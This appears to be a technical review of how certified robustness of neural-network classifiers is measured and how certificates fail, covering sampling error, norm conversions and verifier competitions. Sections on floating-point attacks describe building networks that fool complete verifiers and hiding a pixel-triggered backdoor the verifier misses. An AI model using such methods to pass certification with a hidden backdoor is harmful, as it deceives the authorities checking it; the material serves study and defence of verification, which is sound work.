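Some smoothing papers summarize the curve as one number, the average certified radius. This is the sum of the certified radii of all correctly classified inputs, divided by the total number of inputs, so each wrong answer or abstention counts as zero. It equals the area under the curve.

A higher average certified radius doesn't always mean a more useful classifier. Suppose classifier A certifies half of its inputs to a radius of 0.9 and none of the rest, while B certifies every input to 0.4. A has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. But against an attacker limited to a radius of 0.3, B's guarantee covers every input and A's covers only half.

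The average also gives more weight to gains on inputs that are already easy. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), which rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an input's radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.25σ. A training method can therefore improve its average by increasing p on easy inputs at the expense of hard ones.

A useless classifier can have a high average certified radius. One that gives the same answer for every image gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and with 100,000 noisy copies of each image it certifies those correct answers to a radius of 3.81σ. Its average certified radius is therefore 0.381σ, which grows without limit as σ increases and reaches 0.48 at σ = 1.25. For comparison, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists certified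 accuracies for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 that fall from 75.3% at radius 0 to 26.1% at radius 0.75, and the area under that curve is about 0.42.

### What has to accompany each figure

Neither figure means much without the settings behind it.

- For a verifier's certified accuracy, a reader needs the verifier, the time limit per input and the hardware.
- For a smoothing certificate, a reader needs σ, the number of noisy copies and the permitted chance of error for each input, and also whether abstentions count as failures.
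- For accuracy under attack, a reader needs the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts, or the version of a standard test. If the model is randomised, the number of gradient draws that the attacker averaged matters too.
- For both, a reader needs the number of test inputs, how the researchers chose them, and whether the percentages refer to all inputs or only to those classified correctly before the attack.

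Certification is slow, so researchers often run it on a subset of the test set, which adds sampling error. If a share p of n randomly chosen inputs is certified, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Inputs | Margin at 50% certified | Margin at 90% certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

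A lead of five points on 100 inputs, or of one or two points on 1,000, could easily be due to chance. Many papers on certified training report even smaller improvements.

The gap between empirical and certified accuracy has a smaller sampling error when both are measured on the same inputs. Suppose 68% of 1,000 inputs survive an attack and a verifier certifies 65%. If these are the same 1,000 inputs, the gap is the 30 that survive the attack but are not certified, or 3.0 ± 1.1 percentage points. If the two figures come from separate samples of 1,000, the gap is 3.0 ± 4.1 points and could well be zero. Using the same inputs also reduces the error when comparing two defences. If, out of the same 1,000 inputs, defence A certifies 40 that B does not and B certifies 20 that A does not, A's lead is 2.0 ± 1.5 points.

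### Converting between norms

The farthest points of an ℓ∞ ball are its corners, where every coordinate has moved by ε. With d coordinates, their ℓ2 distance from the centre is ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius

ε = r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. For the same ℓ2 radius, the ℓ∞ radius covered is smaller on larger images.

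| Images | Values per image | ℓ∞ radius covered by an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 | ℓ2 certificate needed to cover ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4.6/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1.2/255 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one loses just as much. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031.

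The converted guarantee is valid, but it understates the robustness of a method built for the other norm. Occasionally it is still informative. LipNeXt certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. AD-CERT certified 65.08% at almost the same ℓ∞ radius, 2/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only about nine points lower, and its clean accuracy is 92.7% against AD-CERT's 79.21%. LipNeXt is a much larger network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two training methods, but someone choosing between the finished networks might well prefer LipNeXt.

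Comparing a certificate with an attack in another norm first requires a conversion, so that the certified region contains every perturbation the attacker may use.

### ℓ2 certificates plotted against ℓ∞ attacks

Dhar and colleagues designed HyCAS, a network with limited Lipschitz constants and random noise inside its layers, to do well on both measures. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they plot its certified accuracy against the ℓ2 radius together with its accuracy under attack against the ℓ∞ radius. Where accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy at small radii, they take the gap as confirmation that certificates underestimate robustness. They attribute the wider gap at large radii to the different norms.

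But the mismatch between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ affects the whole plot. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, Dhar and colleagues certified 23.4% of the images at radius 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the certified figure to compare with that attack is between 12.5% and 23.4%. On 224 × 224 ImageNet images, their largest radius, 2.0, covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 1.3/255.

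For a fixed network, certified and empirical robustness both fall as their radii grow, because a larger ball contains more possible mistakes. Some papers describe the resulting downward slope of the curves as a trade-off between the two, but a trade-off would require a change to the network that raises one figure and lowers the other at fixed radii.

The two figures for HyCAS may not describe the same network. On HAM10000, a set of photographs of skin lesions, its certified accuracy at radius 0 is 97.2% in one table, but its clean accuracy is 74.6% in the table of attack results. Certified accuracy at radius 0 cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the two tables must refer to different networks, tasks or test images.

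The certified radius is the difference between the two highest average scores divided by 4, which relies on the whole network having a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Dhar and colleagues show that each block has a constant of at most 2 and conclude that a stack of blocks does too, but two such blocks in a row can have a constant of 4. The usual smoothing formula cannot replace this argument. For CIFAR-10, the table lists 8.52% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Certifying that radius with the usual formula would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies per image, all classified the same way. These certified accuracies are therefore not proven lower bounds unless a separate argument limits the constant of the whole stack.

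The attack results have wide error ranges. On HAM10000 at 8/255, HyCAS leads the next-best defence by 3.1 points under a gradient attack. Each figure is a mean over five training runs with a standard deviation of more than three points, so the lead is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Different norms and different denominators

Li (2026) acknowledges a similar mismatch in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. Li trained language models with eight billion parameters to sort records of network traffic into normal use and several kinds of attack. Each record lists features such as port numbers and packet sizes, which a program turns into text for the model. An attacker can directly set only 14 of the 25 features in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 25 of the 82 in HIKARI-2021. Li added smoothing noise to those features alone, so the certificate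 covers only changes to them.

Of the HIKARI-2021 inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, 98.4% survived an attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. Li certified 81.7% of all inputs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. As Li points out, the two figures use different norms and denominators, so the 16.7-point difference between them does not measure the gap between empirical and certified robustness.

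Li's other results allow a rough correction for both differences. Multiplying the survival rate by the smoothed model's accuracy (88% for HIKARI-2021 and 79% for CIC-IDS-2018) converts it to a share of all inputs. To correct for the norm, the ℓ2 radius must be 0.05 × √25 = 0.25 for 25 features and 0.187 for 14. Li reports certified accuracy at both radii.

| | HIKARI-2021 | CIC-IDS-2018 |
|---|---|---|
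| Survived, of initially correct inputs | 98.4% | 91.4% |
| Survived, of all inputs | about 87% | about 72% |
| Certified at ℓ2 0.05 | 81.7% | 67.5% |
| Certified at the ℓ2 radius that covers the attack | 65.0% | 55.0% |

The uncorrected differences were 17 points on HIKARI-2021 and 24 on CIC-IDS-2018. Correcting only the denominator shrinks the difference to about five points on both datasets. Correcting the norm as well widens it to about 22 points on HIKARI-2021 and 17 on CIC-IDS-2018, so the two mismatches had partly cancelled out in the uncorrected figures.

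The two figures cannot be meaningfully compared at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. Every initially correct HIKARI-2021 input remained correctly classified under attack, but a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 to cover all perturbations within that ℓ∞ radius. Li used 200 noisy copies at σ = 0.25, which gives a certified radius of at most 0.456 even when all 200 votes agree, so no input could have been certified at 0.75, however robust the model.

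Li reports a median certified radius of 0.456 on HIKARI-2021 for both models, which is the maximum that the number of copies allows. At least half of the inputs on which the models did not abstain must therefore have had unanimous votes, so the median reflects the number of copies more than the models' robustness.

Li suggests that the small number of copies makes the certified figures too low. Using 1,000 copies raised certified accuracy by 4.1 points on HIKARI-2021 for the model in the table, but by only 1.2 points on average over six combinations of model and dataset. The attack probably accounts for more of the remaining difference, because its adversarial examples came from a different model, a collection of decision trees. An attack aimed at the language model could find more failures.

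Li certified only 40 records from each class, for a total of 120 from HIKARI-2021 and 160 from CIC-IDS-2018. With so few records, the 95% confidence interval for the 81.7% figure runs from 74% to 88%. Because each class has the same number of records, the figure also does not measure accuracy on ordinary traffic, where some classes are more common than others.

### Comparing training methods by their trade-off curves

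Even figures with the same norm, radius and test set can be misleading, because each describes only one version of a training method. MTL-IBP has a weight α for its interval loss, and SABR has a box size τ. Changing these settings shifts the balance between clean and certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that researchers should compare the whole range of results. They look for each method's Pareto front, the networks for which no other version is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

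Three of the SABR networks they found for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show why a single point is not enough.

| SABR network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| Middle of the front | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| Highest certified accuracy | 79.90% | 64.49% |

The second network has four points more certified accuracy than the first and about one point less clean accuracy. The third gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy over the second and loses two more points of clean accuracy. A researcher who tunes for certified accuracy alone would publish the third network, though many users would prefer the second.

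Which network a paper reports for each method can also decide which method seems better. One MTL-IBP network reached 81.54% clean and 62.82% certified accuracy, and SABR's middle network beats it on both. Another MTL-IBP network reached 79.10% clean and 64.61% certified accuracy, and its certified accuracy is slightly higher than that of any of these SABR networks. Earlier papers followed no common rule for this choice. Some tuned for certified accuracy, one tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, and most did not say what they tuned for.

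For each method and radius, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over 300 trained networks, using the same budget for every method. The search varied general settings, such as the learning rate, and settings specific to each method. Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so they guided the search with bounds that were quick to compute and then ran α,β-CROWN on selected networks from the Pareto front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

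This search improved many older results, often by a lot. The published figures below come from CTBENCH, which tried to tune these methods fairly.

| Data and radius | Method | Published: clean, certified | Retuned: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
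| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |

On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in certified accuracy shrinks from 6.8 points to 3.3 after retuning, and SABR now has the higher clean accuracy. Another retuned SABR network reached 28.86% certified accuracy, less than two points behind MTL-IBP. Much of the apparent difference between the methods came from tuning. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared contribute to the joint front, including plain IBP, the oldest. They conclude that certified training has made little progress at large radii since IBP appeared.

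AD-CERT also compares less favorably with MTL-IBP once MTL-IBP is retuned. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's best certified accuracy is 28.19%, below the retuned MTL-IBP's 30.67%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT leads the best retuned MTL-IBP network by 0.47 points. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points because training the same configuration with different random seeds gave standard deviations that large.

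The retuned figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test set. This is common practice in the field, but they call it "clearly problematic". Choosing the best of 300 networks by their results on the test images favours networks that did well partly by luck. When they tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, every resulting front for CIFAR-10 was worse at 2/255, and most were worse at 8/255. Setting those images aside may also have left fewer to learn from, so test-set tuning may not explain the whole difference.

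The fast bounds are another weakness. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the ranking by these bounds correlated only weakly with the final ranking by α,β-CROWN (0.33 over ten networks). Complete verification adds most in this setting, so the search may have missed better MTL-IBP networks.

On CIFAR-10, a shorter time limit of 100 seconds per image was enough to recover most of the networks on the fronts. At 2/255, it cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold savings, although Kaulen and colleagues claim more than tenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. A short limit is therefore good enough for choosing between networks, but it understates what a verifier can prove about them, since longer limits still raised the certified accuracies.

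### When the two measures rank defences differently

To check their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained four networks using published settings for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. They measured accuracy under attack and the share of inputs that CROWN certified without branch and bound.

| Training | Under attack | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 68.76% | 50.09% |
| SABR | 64.06% | 46.29% |
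| CROWN-IBP | 57.82% | 53.97% |
| IBP | 57.50% | 53.21% |

The MTL-IBP and SABR networks have the highest accuracy under attack but the lowest certified accuracy, because the bounds used to certify them are weak. In the papers that introduced these methods, complete verifiers certified 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR with the same settings. Both figures are above 57.82%, the most that any verifier could certify for the retrained CROWN-IBP network. If retraining changed little, MTL-IBP and SABR produced more robust networks than CROWN-IBP.

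The same reasoning works for any two networks evaluated at the same radius on the same test inputs. If one network's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, the first is more robust, however loose the bounds are. If the ranges between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap, we can't tell from these figures which network is more robust, as with AD-CERT's student and its adversarially trained teacher at 2/255.

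Sometimes a change improves both certified and empirical robustness, but by different amounts. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, partly from their neighbours, when an attacker adds or removes connections. It found that networks are more robust if they process a node's own features separately from its neighbours', because changing connections leaves the node's own features intact. Compared with standard models, these networks were up to 11.1 times more certifiably robust and performed up to 40% better under attack.

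Each of these two numbers is the largest of several comparisons, and they may come from different networks or graphs, so we can't conclude from them that the design helps certificates more than it helps against attacks. A ratio can also be large because the baseline is tiny. For example, raising certified accuracy from 1% to 11% is an elevenfold increase, but it still leaves 89% of the inputs uncertified.

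### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Check that both figures describe the same trained network. Different clean accuracies in the two tables are a warning sign.
2. Convert the radii to one norm, and make sure that the certified region contains everything the attacker may use.
3. Express both figures as shares of all test inputs, with errors and abstentions counted as failures.
4. Look up the verifier and its time limit, or the number of noisy copies and the largest radius they can certify.
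5. Look up the attack, and for an unusual or randomised model, whether anyone designed an attack for it.
6. Work out the margin of error from the number of inputs, and ignore smaller leads unless both methods ran on the same inputs.
7. Compare clean accuracy too, and find out whether the authors tuned the baselines as thoroughly as their own method and on which data.
8. Call one network more robust only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack.

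## When an attack succeeds inside a certified region

A correct certificate rules out every adversarial example in its region, so if someone finds one there, the certificate is false and some condition behind it must have failed. The theorem is rarely at fault, but a certificate also assumes that the computer's arithmetic matches the arithmetic of the proof, that the verifier's code has no bugs, and that the network in use is the one the verifier analysed. A smoothing certificate also assumes that the random votes were not unusually favourable.

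### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks use real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in double precision and 7 in single). Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2,020 gives the correct answer, 2,020.

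Rounding can make a certified radius too large. The linear classifier from the first section has an exact ℓ2 radius of 0.5 / 2.8, or about 0.17857. A computer that kept only three digits would report 0.179, and the region of that radius contains an adversarial example. With 16 digits the error is far smaller, but the reported radius can still be too large.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for rounding errors in ℓ2 certificates. On linear classifiers, their attack moves the input towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified radius. It then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values, looking for one that changes the prediction without exceeding the radius.

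Success was judged by two tests. The weak test computes the length of the change to the input in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Rounding may make that length too small, so a change slightly outside the region can pass. The strong test uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true length, so an attack that passes it proves the certificate wrong.

| Certified model | Success in the weak test | Success in the strong test |
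|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear MNIST classifiers, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | – |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, integer programming | 15.83% | – |

The large difference between the two tests suggests that many of the weak successes come from measuring the change, not from the certificate. For the neural networks, only the weak test is available. Jin and colleagues also chose the radii there in an unusual way, by first finding an adversarial example and then running the verifier at exactly that distance, where the smallest error matters. The share of false certificates at a radius chosen in advance is therefore presumably far lower than 15.83%.

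### Attackers who choose the input

An attacker who can submit any image can look for one that the verifier only just certifies. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this against MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can barely prove it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
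2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Add tiny random changes to patches of the resulting image, keeping those that lower the margin, until rounding errors in the real network change its answer.

The experiment used 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five programs for computing the same network. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in half of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in about a fifth of the cases that used the other four programs. A certificate that holds for one program can therefore fail for another that runs the same weights.

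Looser verifiers are harder to exploit in this way. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify images so close to the boundary. This looseness acts as an unintended safety margin. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they defeated CROWN too, by building one with a neuron whose maximum input is exactly zero. CROWN proves that this neuron never switches on, but when the network runs, rounding errors switch it on and change the answer.

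### Attackers who supply the network

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built fragile networks that would pass the check if a company submitted them to an authority that certifies AI systems. One neuron adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If ω is above 2⁵³ and the solver adds the 1 earlier, it gets 0. The neuron then seems to have no effect, so the verifier reports that the network always gives the same answer.

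They tested 8,500 combinations of settings with three different solvers. MIPVerify declared the network robust every time, although an adversarial example existed.

Such large weights would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues replaced each one with a product of ordinary weights over many layers. With 50 layers, an average weight of about 2 is enough. At ω = 2⁵⁴, all three solvers gave wrong results for this version in at least 92% of cases, and at larger values they always did. Zombori and colleagues also used the construction to add a backdoor to an existing digit classifier. Slightly brightening the top-left pixel triggers behaviour that the verifier misses.

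Adding very small random changes to the weights defeats this attack, presumably because the two huge terms then no longer cancel. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible. Perfect arithmetic in the verifier would not be enough to prevent failures, because a network could be robust in real numbers, so that the proof is correct, and still give wrong outputs on a computer that adds its terms in an unfavourable order.

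### Repairs

Jin and colleagues proposed outward rounding, which replaces every number in the calculation with an interval. The program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value lies between them. In the three-digit example, the radius becomes the interval from 0.178 to 0.179, and the program reports 0.178. Jin and colleagues proved that this lower end is a valid radius if the certification method is valid in real arithmetic and every step has an interval version. On random linear classifiers, outward rounding reduced the attack's success rate to zero in both tests. They did not test it on neural networks.

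Subtracting a small fixed amount from the radius is simpler but unreliable, because rounding errors depend on the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In one extreme linear classifier, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Jia and Rinard likewise warn against proving robustness at 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999.

The running network also makes rounding errors. If these errors change its margin by at most E, the verifier has to prove that the margin in exact arithmetic stays above E. E depends on the order of operations, the number of digits and shortcuts such as Winograd convolution, so Jia and Rinard ask developers to state which implementations a certificate covers.

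Quantisation can remove the dependence on operation order. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of fixed steps, every exact sum is a multiple of some known spacing. If that spacing is 0.01 and the computed sum is off by less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Jia and Rinard also consider solvers that use exact fractions, but these would probably be slow, and their proofs would apply only to networks that also run in exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for Lipschitz certificates.

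Randomised smoothing also needs a correction for rounding. Its proof assumes that shifting an image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount, but rounding can leave traces of the original pixel values in the copies. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel at 0 gives 0.0123. A pixel at 1 can never produce that value, because noise of −0.988 gives 0.012 and the next representable value, −0.987, gives 0.013. A base classifier designed to detect such traces could recognise the original image and vote in a way that produces a certified radius that does not hold. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to do this, but the theorem is supposed to cover every base classifier.

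Rounding the final radius down does not correct for floating-point errors in adding noise to pixels. One solution is to store both as whole multiples of a common step, which makes the addition exact. The proof must then use the probabilities of this discrete noise instead of the Gaussian ones.

### How the verifier competition handles disagreements

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample sometimes produced different outputs on different machines, so a tool could find a real failure that the organisers could not reproduce. The organisers scored the results twice, once with an exact check of each counterexample and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

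| Tool | Errors, exact check | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule. For the other tools, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. The tolerance thus turned 433 accepted proofs into errors, most of them from one tool.

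These 433 proofs are not necessarily wrong. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The 2026 rules separate wrong proofs from these tolerance cases. A counterexample's input must obey the stated limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. The organisers' run also uses floating point, so borderline cases can still depend on the software used.

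### Wrong answers and missing counterexamples

When tools disagree, the tool that reports a failure must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that reported a proof receive the 150-point penalty. Otherwise, the tool that reported the failure receives it. The published error counts for 2026 combine incorrect proofs and unsupported failure reports.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Accepted answers |
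|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Agate's 955 penalties are probably not all for false proofs. On one set of 45 true and 17 false properties, it received 17 penalties and no credit for any answer. A tool that claimed to prove every property would have earned credit for the 45 true ones. More likely, Agate identified the 17 false properties but did not return valid counterexamples.

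The counts can also be too low, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with networks that contain hidden counterexamples, so the correct answer is known in advance. The 2026 competition included 60 such cases. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of them and received its only penalty on one of the others. NeuralSAT found them in 13 and received eight penalties.

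The leading tool received one penalty against 3,164 accepted answers, which is good evidence that its gross errors are rare but weaker evidence about proofs that no other tool could challenge. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### False certificates by chance

A smoothing certificate can be false even if the software and arithmetic are perfect. If each of 10,000 certificates had the full 0.1% chance of error that the procedure usually allows, ten would be false on average, and more than 20 would be false about 0.2% of the time.

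A chance error means that the program overestimated p, the leading class's probability. The certified radius may still be safe, because it is calculated for the worst possible base classifier with the estimated p. If ten certificates had chance errors, usually fewer than ten of them would have an adversarial example inside the certified region.

Lowering the failure probability to 10⁻⁷ per input gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates hold simultaneously. The largest certifiable radius shrinks only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ for 100,000 unanimous votes.

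Repeating the certification with new noise helps to identify a chance error, because an unlucky draw will almost certainly not recur, while a software bug usually will. The total count also helps, since chance would be a very unlikely explanation if attacks found genuine adversarial examples inside 25 of 10,000 certified regions.

Jin and colleagues report success rates of up to 21% on MNIST against smoothing certificates with a failure probability of 0.1%. Chance errors in certification cannot explain that rate. But checking whether an attack succeeded also requires a vote over noisy samples, and near the edge of the certified region the leading class may have barely more than half of the probability. The vote can then return the wrong class by chance, so some of the reported successes may not be failures of the certificate.

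### Attacks that refute nothing

Many successful attacks on certified models do not contradict the certificates. If a CIFAR-10 image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move it by up to 1.74 in ℓ2. The attack contradicts the certificate only if the change it finds has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, which is easy to check. An ℓ2 attack that succeeds only at a larger radius does not contradict the certificate either. Nor does an adversarial example for the base network of a smoothed classifier, because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's vote.

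Correct certificates can help an attacker, because an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip every change inside it. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to search for the smallest successful change. It found the smallest one 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

### Spoofed certificates

An adversarial example can have a certificate of its own. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), by Ghiasi and colleagues, introduces the Shadow Attack, which makes large but hard-to-notice changes to an image. The certified classifier then gives the wrong label and certifies it with a large radius. Ghiasi and colleagues call this a "spoofed" certificate but acknowledge that it does not invalidate the certified method.

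In the two-neuron network with c = 1.5, for example, the margin at x = 0 is 1.5, and the correct answer holds up to a distance of 1.5. At x = 3 the margin is −1.5, so the network gives the other answer, which also holds up to a distance of 1.5. If x = 3 is an altered version of x = 0, the network has a valid certificate for a wrong answer there.

If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, and the inputs have valid certified radii r and s in the same norm, their certified regions cannot overlap, so the inputs are at least r + s apart. An altered image that gets a different label from the original therefore lies outside the original's certified region.

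The attack doesn't affect certified accuracy, because researchers calculate it on test images with known labels. The attack matters to someone who receives an image of unknown origin and treats a large certified radius as a sign that the label is right.

### Attacking a certified model as a test

Running attacks on certified inputs is still a useful test of the software. The attack has to use the certificate's own norm and radius, and it has to run on the same program that will be used in practice. The tester should compare the results image by image, since totals can hide errors. For example, a verifier might certify 450 of 1,000 images while the model classifies 650 correctly under attack. These totals are consistent, but if five of the certified images are among the 350 misclassified under attack, five certificates are false. BRONet's accuracy under AutoAttack stayed above its certified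 accuracy at every radius. Valid certificates require this, but it doesn't rule out a few false ones.

Such tests easily expose common bugs. If ten of 1,000 certificates are false and an attack has a 50% chance of finding each failure, it misses all ten only about 0.1% of the time. Rare failures and failures at the edge of the region are much harder to find. Jin and colleagues needed input changes whose size differed from the certified radius only in the 13th decimal place, and they note that ordinary attacks such as PGD cannot find these.

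An attack can also miss adversarial examples that were deliberately hidden. On the competition's 60 test cases with known answers, SuperSimple, which searches for adversarial examples with PGD, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. If a faulty verifier had certified those 45 cases, SuperSimple's attack would not have exposed any of the errors.

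## What neither figure covers

Even a certificate free of rounding errors and software bugs establishes only that a prediction stays the same within the perturbation set. Researchers disagree about how much security this provides. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make models secure and may even do harm. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that certification has practical value. They disagree partly because they have different users in mind. A researcher has a labelled test set, while the operator of a deployed system has one unlabelled input at a time.

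### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate is computed without the correct label, so a wrong prediction can have one too. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether someone has altered the input. An altered input can also have a certificate, as the spoofed certificates in the previous section showed.

An extreme example is a randomised version of the constant classifier from earlier sections. It returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, so every input gets a valid certificate. If there are ten equally common classes, only 10% of the certified predictions are correct.

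The example shows that the share of inputs with a certificate does not measure quality. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct predictions, and it is also 10% here. But an operator without labels would learn nothing from seeing a certificate on every input.

Real networks respond to their inputs, so stable predictions may be correct more often than unstable ones. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this on ten classes of traffic signs. Their ordinary convolutional network was 92.7% accurate. At an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.003, the verifier certified correct predictions for about 75% of the images and wrong ones for about 1%. Roughly 1.3% of the certified predictions were therefore wrong, compared with 7.3% of all predictions and about a quarter of the uncertified ones.

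These images were unaltered, and 0.003 is less than one step on the 256-level scale. The result supports using certificates to catch ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can search for a wrong prediction with a large certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, because they lie near decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical support.

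Cullen and colleagues also worry that if developers describe a model as "guaranteed" robust, users may expect more protection than the proof provides and neglect other safeguards. They call this "security theater". The warning is plausible, but they offer no study of how users of certified models behave. They also concede that incomplete protection can still improve security. They recommend showing certified radii only to people with trusted access to the model, because attackers can use the radii to guide their search.

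### What certified accuracy promises under attack

Mangal and colleagues answer the objection about correctness with a theorem. Let D be the distribution of unaltered inputs. An attacker may change each input in any way, by a distance of at most ε, and D′ is the distribution of the results. Then

certified accuracy on D ≤ expected accuracy on D′.

The theorem assumes that the true label stays the same within ε of every input. It also assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, so their perturbation sets don't overlap.

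The proof considers one input at a time. If the model classifies x correctly and the certifier proves it robust, the prediction is the same at the altered input x′. The true label is also the same there, so the prediction at x′ is correct. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy therefore remains correctly classified after any allowed change. (The published statement of the theorem uses a strict inequality, but the proof gives ≤. For the constant classifier, both sides are 10%.)

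A test set only provides an estimate of certified accuracy on D. Mangal and colleagues connect the two with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value. With n test inputs and a permitted chance of error δ, certified accuracy on D is at least the measured value minus

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

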